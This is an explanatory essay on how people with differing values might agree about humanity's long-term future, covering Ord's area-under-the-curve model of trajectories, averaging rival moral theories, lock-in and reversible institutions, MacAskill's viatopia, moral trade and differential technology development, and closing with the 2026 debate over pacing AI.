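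The objection matters for agreement because people may find it much easier to agree about which futures are terrible than about which are ideal. The farmer and her neighbour disagreed about the best use of the hillside, but both wanted to avoid ruined soil. If the difference between a terrible future and a decent one is larger than the difference between a decent one and the best, then people already agree about much of what is at stake. This is obscured in the product model because its scale starts at zero. A contributor to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns that the model can also make good futures sound barren, since even our own world without its suffering might have only a tiny fraction of the highest possible value.

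### Why present agreement might not last

People with very different values already agree that health and wealth are good. But these are largely means to other ends, as is capability, which a monk and a general can both use. People may stop agreeing once they have as much of such means as they need.

Suppose one villager thinks that only pleasure matters and another thinks that what matters is people getting what they want. Both would build a hospital, because sick people have less pleasure and fewer satisfied wishes. They would also agree on curing disease, ending poverty and many further improvements, perhaps including some far beyond anything people can do today, but eventually they would disagree. If machines could redesign minds, the first villager might aim for a state of undifferentiated bliss in which nobody wanted anything in particular. The second might prefer people with demanding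 ambitions, who often felt tired and frustrated while pursuing them but eventually fulfilled them.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think that people's values may also be similar only because nobody has reflected very much. More reflection could drive their values apart, just as two people who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles.

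They model reflection as a random walk, like the villagers' coin-toss drift, but with each person's view moving on a plane. After *n* steps of length one, the average squared distance between two people's views is 2*n* if they move independently, so the typical gap is √(2*n*). That is about 14 steps after 100 steps, and a hundred times as much reflection makes the gap ten times as wide.

The result holds only if nothing pulls the walkers together. Suppose that before each random step, both also move a tenth of the way towards a fixed point that the arguments support. The average squared gap then levels off at 2/(1 − 0.9²), or about 10.5, so the walkers stay only about three steps apart however long they walk. The random walk shows what reflection would do if arguments had no common direction, but it gives no reason to think they have none. Huemer believes moral truth exerts such a pull, and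 an anti-realist might expect shared human nature to exert a weaker one.

### If there is a moral truth

Realism makes convergence more likely, but Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that it would be enough for people to agree on the best future and bring it about. Most of those with power would have to reach the correct view and also be moved to act on it. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that view to strike most people as strange, even alien, since nothing guarantees that it resembles what people already want.

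Philosophers disagree about whether a person can sincerely believe that something is wrong and feel no reluctance to do it. If this is impossible, learning the moral truth would change what a person wants, and she might prefer not to learn it. This may be why some people avoid lectures on how much they should give to charity. If it is possible, everyone might learn the truth and carry on as before, like people who accept that they ought to give to charity but don't give.

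People may also care more about particular causes than about doing whatever is best. A villager who wants to protect the wolves may believe this is best, but keep protecting them after someone convinces her it is not. Moorhouse and MacAskill think most people's values are like hers, and that few people act as if they knew very little about moral truths and were eager to learn them.

This describes most people fairly, but the truth may not be so alien. The claim that pain is bad, the realist's best case, is not strange, and hardly anyone needs persuading to act on it when the pain is their own. Realists can reasonably expect agreement in plain cases like this. They have less reason to expect it about how many people there should be, or whether to create servants who love their work. The beings whose interests are at stake in these questions may not exist yet, or may never complain, so there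 would be no protests like those that corrected earlier mistakes.

### If there is not

If there is no moral truth independent of people's values, morality is less likely to require things that people do not want, but different people want different things. If "better" means better by my present preferences, I cannot expect everyone to come to share them, partly because some of them are about me. An anti-realist can appeal instead to the values that people would hold after reflection, but Moorhouse and MacAskill think reflection leaves too many details open for everyone to reach the same values.

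Two people who have both become classical utilitarians, and so want as much happiness as possible, still have to agree on what happiness is, which kinds of brain or computer produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, including ones nobody has had. Parfit doubted that the pleasures of quenching a thirst, solving a problem, reading a tragedy and knowing that one's child is happy have any distinctive quality in common. If these pleasures share no such quality, the two utilitarians cannot settle their disagreement by examining the experiences more closely. People with broader values also have to decide how much knowledge or beauty is worth how much happiness, and everyone has to choose how to reflect in the first place.

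Suppose there are twenty open questions with two possible answers each. If two judges answered independently and at random, their chance of agreeing on all twenty would be about one in a million. Shared human nature should improve the odds, but even a 90 per cent chance of agreement on each question would give them only about a 12 per cent chance of agreeing on all twenty.

An anti-realist might answer that brains provide a target for judges to converge on, because everyone is drawn to some states and repelled by others. But people also value hard exercise and sad films, which they might find unpleasant in another setting. Others expect that after reflection they would want other people to get what those people want, which would make differences matter less. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this hope to a six-year-old's confidence that she and a classmate will be best friends for ever. The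 comparison is a little unfair, since many adults who disagree about a great deal still want others to get what they want. But this desire would bring agreement only on letting people differ, and some people will want things that others cannot accept, such as willing servants.

### Better advice and greater wealth

Perhaps people disagree because moral philosophy is too hard for them. Bostrom once compared the most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, because they can barely do philosophy at all. Machines that reasoned much better than people could correct factual mistakes and point out contradictions. This would help when a moral dispute is really about facts, as when two people disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences.

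Advice would not help people agree if they start from different values and make no mistakes. Many people would also choose advisers who shared their outlook, as politicians do now, and ask how to get what they want rather than whether they should want it. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone who is buying his partner a birthday present and suspects that, after endless reflection, he would no longer see why his partner's interests should come first. He would probably buy the present anyway. An adviser might also be unable to explain its conclusions, much as we would struggle to explain online privacy to a Sumerian priest.

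Abundance might make people more generous even if it did not make them wiser. Additional comforts matter less to a person the more she already has, while the value of helping others may fall more slowly. Let *x* be what she spends on herself and *y* what she spends on others, and suppose her satisfaction is 10√*x* + *y*. She gains more by spending on herself until *x* reaches 25, and more by giving after that, so she gives away nothing if she has 25 units of wealth and 975 if she has 1,000.

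Billionaires today give away only a small share of their income. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that they hold about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that income. Giving makes up a larger share of their spending, perhaps 20 to 50 per cent, because they reinvest most of their income. Even in a much richer world, some selfish wants might be impossible to satisfy, such as the desire for ever more galaxies or for more monuments than a rival has. Generous people may also disagree about which causes to support, so greater wealth could let each of them pursue a different ideal on a larger scale.

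MacAskill once expected the future, if humanity survives, to contain less than 1 per cent of the value it could have. He now puts the figure at 5 to 10 per cent. Moorhouse and MacAskill place more hope in trade between people who continue to disagree than in everyone coming to share the same values.

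## Choosing a technological course when values are in dispute

People must decide which research to fund and which machines to build while they still disagree about values. Some philosophers have therefore looked for ways to compare technological courses without knowing much about the distant future, and for policies that people with different values could all support.

### The future as the area under a curve

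The most exact method comes from Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. Toby Ord, who devised the reversal test with Bostrom, draws humanity's trajectory, its course over time, as a curve. The height of the curve, v(t), is the value that humanity achieves per year at time t. The present is time 0 and humanity's end is time τ. The whole future is worth the area under the curve between them:

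V = ∫ v(t) dt, from 0 to τ

This area equals the average height, v̄, multiplied by the duration, τ. A future that lasted a thousand years at an average of 60 units a year would be worth 60,000 units.

The judge's values determine what the units measure. A classical utilitarian would plot happiness minus suffering, while someone else might also count knowledge, equality or wild land. Ord's two main assumptions are that value is at least roughly numerical, so that it makes sense to add amounts of it, and that each contribution to value has a date, so that the value of the future is the sum of the values of its moments.

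These assumptions exclude some judges. A villager who cannot weigh light against forest has no single number to plot. Someone who cares about the average well-being of everyone who will ever live can't calculate that average one year at a time. Reversing the order of the centuries would not change the area under the graph, so anyone who agrees with Masny that the shape of a history matters would have to leave out part of what they value. Ord adds that the area omits any part of morality that does not concern value, such as rules that nobody may break.

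Ord distinguishes four simple changes to the curve:

- An **advancement** makes everything after today happen earlier by the same amount of time.
- A **speed-up** makes everything happen at a faster rate from now on, so that people achieve in 100 years what would have taken 101.
- A **gain** adds a fixed amount of value at every later time. Saving a species from extinction might do this, if its existence is worth the same every year.
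- An **enhancement** raises value by a fixed proportion at every later time, as a permanent improvement in the values that guide humanity might.

The table shows the results of his formulas for a thousand-year future in which value is 1 now, 60 on average and 100 at the end. For advancements and speed-ups, the result depends on whether humanity still ends on the same date or also ends earlier.

| Change | Effect on V | Example | Result |
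| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advancement by a years, end fixed | a(v_τ − v₀) | 1 year | +99 |
| Advancement by a years, end moves | −a·v₀ | 1 year | −1 |
| Speed-up by a factor g, end fixed | (v_τ − v̄)(1 − 1/g)τ | 1% | +396 |
| Speed-up by a factor g, end moves | −v̄(1 − 1/g)τ | 1% | −594 |
| Gain of d units a year | dτ | 1 unit | +1,000 |
| Enhancement by a factor m | (m − 1)v̄τ | 1% | +600 |

If the future lasted ten times as long at the same heights, every result would grow tenfold except those for the advancement.

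Most inventions probably amount to advancements, which bring forward something that would have happened anyway. People developed farming independently in at least five parts of the world, so the first farmers mainly made it happen sooner, even though farming looks like a speed-up. If Bostrom's completion conjecture is right, the same is true of most important capabilities. To make a lasting difference, people have to do something that later generations could not or would not do for themselves.

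Preventing extinction meets this condition. Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving some danger, and extinction would leave nothing of value. The future in the table is then worth 48,000 units on average. Raising the chance of survival to 81 per cent adds 600 units, whereas a one-year advancement with a fixed end would add about 79. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) questions whether extinction would leave nothing of value. He thinks there is perhaps an even chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe, in which case part of the effect of preventing human extinction would be to change who lives here.

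MacAskill also compares ensuring survival with improving the survivors' future. He supposes an 80 per cent chance of survival and a future only 10 per cent as good as the best feasible one. Making survival certain would add 20 per cent of 10 per cent, or 2 per cent of the best future's value. Making the surviving future as good as possible would add 80 per cent of 90 per cent, or 72 per cent, which is 36 times as much. But a judge who expects survivors to achieve 80 per cent of the best possible value would put both gains at 16 per cent. MacAskill's comparison therefore depends on how far short of the best he thinks an ordinary good future would fall. He also thinks improving the future is probably harder than preventing catastrophe.

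### Bringing all progress forward by a year

The formula for an advancement does not depend on the shape of the curve. When people bring all progress forward by a small time *a*, they shift the curve to the left and skip its first slice, about *a* wide and v₀ high. If humanity still ends on the same date, they also gain a slice at the far end, about *a* wide and v_τ high, so the overall effect is about a(v_τ − v₀). If the end also comes forward by *a*, they only lose the first slice, so the effect is about −a·v₀.

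Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), a shorter essay by Ord, compares the second case to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song. Faster progress would not change when humanity ends if the cause were the sun burning out or an asteroid strike. It would bring the end forward if people used up their resources faster, or if some future invention were bound to kill everyone soon after its discovery.

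Suppose *a* is one year, v₀ is 1, and two judges disagree about the value of humanity's last year. One expects it to be a triumph and scores it 100, while the other expects people to be miserable in a mechanised world and scores it −10.

| | Final value 100 | Final value −10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End date fixed | +99 | −11 |
| End comes forward | −1 | −1 |

The two judges disagree about whether to hurry if the end is fixed. If the end moves, they agree that hurrying is slightly bad, because the answer then depends only on the value of the present and not on the distant future they dispute. Judges can disagree about the present too. Someone who counts the suffering of farm animals might score it at −3, and so count skipping a year of it as a gain of 3. Ord did not design his curve for this purpose, and he says in a forum discussion, *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*, that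 his trajectories are not meant to measure all the value in the universe.

Ord considers the value of advancing progress extremely sensitive to how humanity ends. The sign of the effect depends on this in each separate case, but a judge who is unsure about the end can still reach a clear verdict if she expects the final value to be high. If *p* is the probability that advancing progress by one year also brings the end forward by a year, the expected effect is (1 − p)v_τ − v₀, where v_τ is the final value and v₀ the initial value. If v_τ is 100 times v₀, the effect stays positive until she is more than 99 per cent sure that the end would come sooner, but if v_τ is only twice v₀, the threshold falls to 50 per cent.

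The final value may also be low even if most of the future is wonderful. A civilisation could flourish for a million years and then dwindle as the stars went out. If its last year were worth only half as much as the present one, permanently bringing everything forward would do slightly more harm than good. Ord points out that the ideal advancement would last until humanity's peak and then fade, so that the best times came sooner but the decline did not.

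### Objections to Ord's result

A commenter in *Responses to Toby Ord's critique of progress studies*, a thread on a forum for people who study progress, objected that Ord seems to assume a zero discount rate. Many economists give later benefits less weight. Suppose a judge discounts value at a rate *r* per year, and an advancement of *a* years also brings humanity's end forward by *a* years. Its effect is about a(rD − v₀), where D is the discounted value of the whole future and v₀ is the current value per year. If D is 200 and v₀ is 1, a one-year advancement adds 3 units at a discount rate of 2 per cent a year, but loses 1 unit with no discounting.

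Ord accepts discounting for money, because later people will probably be richer and get less from each extra dollar, but he rejects it for value itself. He cites evidence that people care roughly equally about benefits to others whenever those benefits arrive. If progress is worth hurrying only because society is impatient, he argues, its supporters are taking from future people to benefit present ones. This argument is persuasive if people in the distant future matter as much as we do. But someone can care less about them without making an arithmetic mistake, so whether to discount is partly a question of value.

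Ord also models progress as jumping forward overnight, which real progress doesn't do. This matters less than it may seem, because people who make two years' worth of changes in one still live through one year at roughly the present level instead of two.

Ord himself raises a more serious difficulty, that skipping a year might also mean skipping its dangers. Suppose each year at humanity's present stage carries a one in a thousand chance of extinction. Avoiding one such year in the 60,000-unit future would save about 60 units on average, far more than the 1 unit people lose by skipping it. This reasoning works for dangers that grow with the time people spend at a stage, such as two nuclear powers keeping their missiles ready to launch, but not for dangers that come with each new invention. People who reach an invention sooner still have to survive it.

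Others reject the whole exercise. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* cites the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people "cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Anyone who ranks possible futures has to make large assumptions about what people will discover and come to value. The objection is strong against the +99, which requires an estimate of humanity's final year, and weaker against the −1, which requires only an estimate of the present. But someone still has to judge whether hurrying would bring the end closer, and that depends partly on technologies nobody has invented yet.

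Ord explicitly does not argue that progress is bad, and his result is consistent with progress being much better than standing still. Historians may be entirely right that technology has improved people's lives so far, but their evidence does not show whether technology also shortens the future.

### Putting rival theories on one scale

A single judge may be unsure which theory of value is correct, and an anti-realist may be similarly unsure what she would value after reflection. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill work through an example with three utilitarian theories. On the first, value has no upper or lower limit, so a future that uses billions of galaxies well can be vastly better than a smaller happy world. On the second, value has both limits, and on the third it has only an upper limit. On all three, extinction scores 0 and the best feasible future scores 1.

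| | No limits | Ceiling and floor | Ceiling only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

If the judge considers the three theories equally likely, she can average their scores. A common-sense utopia then gets (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3, or about 0.533. She should therefore slightly prefer a 54 per cent chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, to a guaranteed common-sense utopia, even though the gamble is clearly worse under two of the three theories.

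Moorhouse and MacAskill then compare two options. The cautious one gives a 90 per cent chance of a common-sense utopia, 5 per cent of a near-best future and 5 per cent of extinction. The ambitious one gives a 70 per cent chance of a near-best future, 20 per cent of extinction and 10 per cent of a dystopia. If we simplify the arithmetic by treating the near-best future as the best one and the dystopia as the worst, the cautious option scores about 0.53 and the ambitious one about −333, because the −10,000 in the last column outweighs everything else.

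But it was arbitrary to make the distance from extinction to the best future equal on all three theories. The theory with no limits and the theory with only a ceiling both count additional suffering in full, however much there already is, so it is natural to make the worst future equally bad on both. The two theories with a ceiling already give the best future the same score, so this change only requires multiplying every score in the "No limits" column by 10,000.

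| Scale | Cautious option | Ambitious option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best future scores 1 on every theory | 0.53 | −333 |
| "No limits" scores multiplied by 10,000 | 167 | 1,667 |

The ranking reverses between the two rows, even though the probabilities and theories are the same. Using their own numbers, Moorhouse and MacAskill also find the ambitious option far ahead on a scale of the second kind. When they give every theory's scores the same statistical spread, the two options are nearly equal, with the cautious one slightly ahead.

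They argue against the first scale using an example from astronomy. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe people might affect is more than a billion times larger than previously thought. This made the best feasible future vastly better according to the theory with no limits. If that future must still score 1, then on this theory all the familiar choices people face become less than a billionth as important as before. It would be absurd for a theory to stop mattering in everyday decisions because astronomers discovered that the universe is larger.

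This counts strongly against the first scale but does not show which scale should replace it. To average the three theories, the judge needs a common unit, just as she would to average the scores of present and future villagers, and none of the theories provides one. She can still average them instead of deciding which is true, but choosing how to do so is partly another judgement about what matters.

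### Keeping choices open

When so much is uncertain, people might at least put off decisions they could never reverse. Such decisions can lead to lock-in, where one set of values or institutions becomes practically impossible to change. Suppose the villagers could build machines that are equally likely to be worth 10 or −10 to them, while staying as they are is worth 0. If they build now and can't undo it, the expected value is 0. If they wait until they know what the machines are worth, they can build them only if the value is 10, which raises the expected value to 5. Economists call this gain of 5 the option value of waiting, and waiting is sensible if the villagers lose less than that through the delay.

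Keeping a choice open means trusting the people who will make it later. The calculation depends on later villagers having the same values as present villagers, but better information. If their values had reversed, they would build only in the case that present villagers score at −10, and waiting would be worth −5 by present values.

MacAskill argues that what people do now could still matter in a million years, even if it doesn't cause extinction. Empires and religions have come and gone throughout history, but he points out that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles. Past rulers died, and they couldn't fix their successors' values. Advanced technology could remove both limits. A government might give an AI system the task of enforcing a constitution and use stored copies of the original system to check that later versions had not drifted. MacAskill compares this to summoning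 the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

To keep such decisions reversible, MacAskill suggests that major new laws and institutions should expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson similarly argued that every constitution and law naturally lapses after 19 years. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, began under interim agreements, and permanent ones took effect nine years later. The temporary terms made it easier for countries other than the United States to join. MacAskill concedes that people might waste enormous resources fighting for influence at each renewal.

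Avoiding lock-in appeals most to people who think they might be wrong or their opponents might win, and much less to those who are confident and in charge. Between 1209 and 1229, Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. Innocent would have seen preserving the Cathars' way of life as an option as preserving a deadly error. MacAskill admits that leaving values open can look reckless to anyone who fears fascists might later take over. Most people who want to keep humanity's options open would still be happy to lock in the abolition of slavery.

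*On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a post on the group blog Crooked Timber about an earlier book by MacAskill, criticises him for treating technology as the cause of lock-in and neglecting institutions. It argues that people who value cultural variety should study the practices that prevent empires and sustain differences without permanent war. MacAskill's later proposals for expiry dates and divided powers partly answer this criticism. But it still applies to anyone who thinks that delaying a technology is enough, since a village with one landowner and no assembly could lose its variety without any new technology.

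### A place from which to choose

MacAskill offers a more positive aim in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026). A viatopia is a halfway stage from which society is likely to reach one of the best possible futures, whichever that proves to be. He compares it to high ground that lost travellers might head for so that they can see more before deciding where to go next. He contrasts it with utopianism, which starts from a picture of the ideal society, and protopianism, which solves the most urgent problems one at a time. Popper called the protopian approach piecemeal engineering, and Kitcher's progress "from" a problem resembles it. MacAskill thinks protopianism gives too little guidance when many enormous problems arrive at once.

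He extends Rawls's idea of primary goods from individuals to whole societies. Whatever future its members wanted, a society would benefit from material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, the ability to trade, and a very low risk of catastrophe. He would add conditions that help it choose well, such as keeping many futures possible, encouraging people to reflect on their values, and letting better arguments win over time. *Why viatopia is important*, a forum post by a supporter, presents political feasibility as a main advantage, since people could support a viatopia without agreeing on where it should lead.

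These societal primary goods raise the same difficulty as capability in general, since the neighbour may not want the farmer to have more of them. Even a low risk of catastrophe is not good by everyone's standards. Someone who expects the future to contain more suffering than happiness gives it a negative total value, so by Ord's arithmetic they would count anything that makes humanity more likely to survive as a loss.

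The conditions for choosing well are even less neutral. Some believers think that faith and obedience matter more than questioning one's values, and parents in a traditional village might think that a society devoted to reflection would erode their way of life. MacAskill also wants a viatopia to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it. That would lock in open debate, and perhaps the liberal institutions that protect it, while leaving most other things open.

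### Trade between people who still disagree

Ord used the term "moral trade" for exchanges that people make because their moral views differ. In an example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob about litter. Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both think the world has improved.

The gains can be large when people value different things. Suppose the valley has 100 fertile acres and 100 steep ones, and the farmer and her neighbour each own half of each kind. The farmer values a fertile acre at 10 and a steep one at 2, while her neighbour values them the other way round. Each holds land worth 600 by their own standards. If they swap so that she has all the fertile land and he has all the steep land, each holds land worth 1,000. Similarly, people who want a common-sense utopia could take the Milky Way and leave other galaxies to a minority who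 want as much total happiness as possible. Both groups could then get nearly everything they hoped for.

Trade helps less when people want the same resources for different purposes. Two worshippers of rival gods may have more similar values than a worshipper and an environmentalist, but they have less to offer each other. Trade also helps less when people care about what others do with their own share. A neighbour who objects to felling trees anywhere in the valley still counts a farmer's new fields as a loss. Someone who thinks it wrong to create willing servants will not be satisfied by a promise to create them only in a distant galaxy.

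The result of a trade also depends on what each side starts with. The wolves and people not yet born own nothing, so they gain only if someone with property bargains for them. A landowner who starts with everything can make trades that leave nobody worse off and still keep nearly everything.

Threats could make bargaining harmful. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat them unless he pays her. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a future in which people use 1 per cent of all resources to carry out the worst possible threats. If harms and benefits weigh equally, this lowers the future's value only from 100 to 98 per cent of the maximum. If harms weigh a hundred times as much, they outweigh all the good done with the other 99 per cent of resources. A rule against threats would help, but people would have to agree on how to tell a threat from a mere refusal to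 help.

### Protective and dangerous technologies

People can also try to change the order in which technologies arrive, an approach known as differential technology development. This is possible even if Bostrom's completion conjecture is true and every important capability arrives eventually. Suppose people will invent both an artificial plague and a reliable defence against it. If the plague comes five years before the defence, and each of those years carries a 2 per cent risk of extinction, the total risk is almost 10 per cent. Avoiding that risk by getting the defence first would be worth almost 5,800 units in the 60,000-unit future, compared with at most 99 for bringing all progress forward by a year.

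In Forethought's essay on advancing progress, Ord argues that if advancing all progress would be bad but advancing some parts would be good, then advancing only the remaining parts would be even worse than advancing everything. He suggests that people might have to promote moral and institutional progress and perhaps even delay some science and technology. Nielsen (2024), a scientist who came to doubt the wisdom of his earlier work on artificial intelligence, similarly argues that deeper understanding gives people more power both to improve the world and to damage it. He asks how a civilisation can make itself safe enough to benefit from that power.

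Sorting technologies into protective and dangerous ones requires forecasts, which can be badly wrong. In 1930, CFCs would have looked like a protective technology. Sorting them also requires a view about whom to protect. Widespread surveillance might stop someone from releasing a plague, but it would also help a government find its critics. MacAskill points out that if defence became much easier than attack, existing powers might hold their positions indefinitely. So a technology that protects people from catastrophe could also contribute to this kind of lock-in, and someone who wants to avoid both has to decide which is worse.

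The dispute over the pace of AI in 2026 involves several of Ord's changes at once. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", the news agency ANI reported that month. President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News and the Associated Press. A slowdown that delayed all progress by a year would be an advancement in reverse. With a fixed end, the hopeful judge would lose 99 units and the gloomy one would gain 11. If the end moved too, both would gain one more year at the present level. But slowing AI alone would not delay everything equally. Supporters can argue that the extra time would make survival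 more likely, while opponents can argue that a country that slowed down alone would let a rival shape the future according to its own values, which might be a permanent loss. Forethought describes the choice as one between accelerating AI "to cure disease and achieve radical abundance" and slowing down to gain wisdom, security and the ability to coordinate. MacAskill had argued in 2025 that American and Chinese leaders would both probably prefer to slow a very rapid explosion in AI capabilities, though each would be tempted to break an agreement and race ahead. People who disagree about the best future could still work together on the factual question of whether the two countries could verify each other's restraint.
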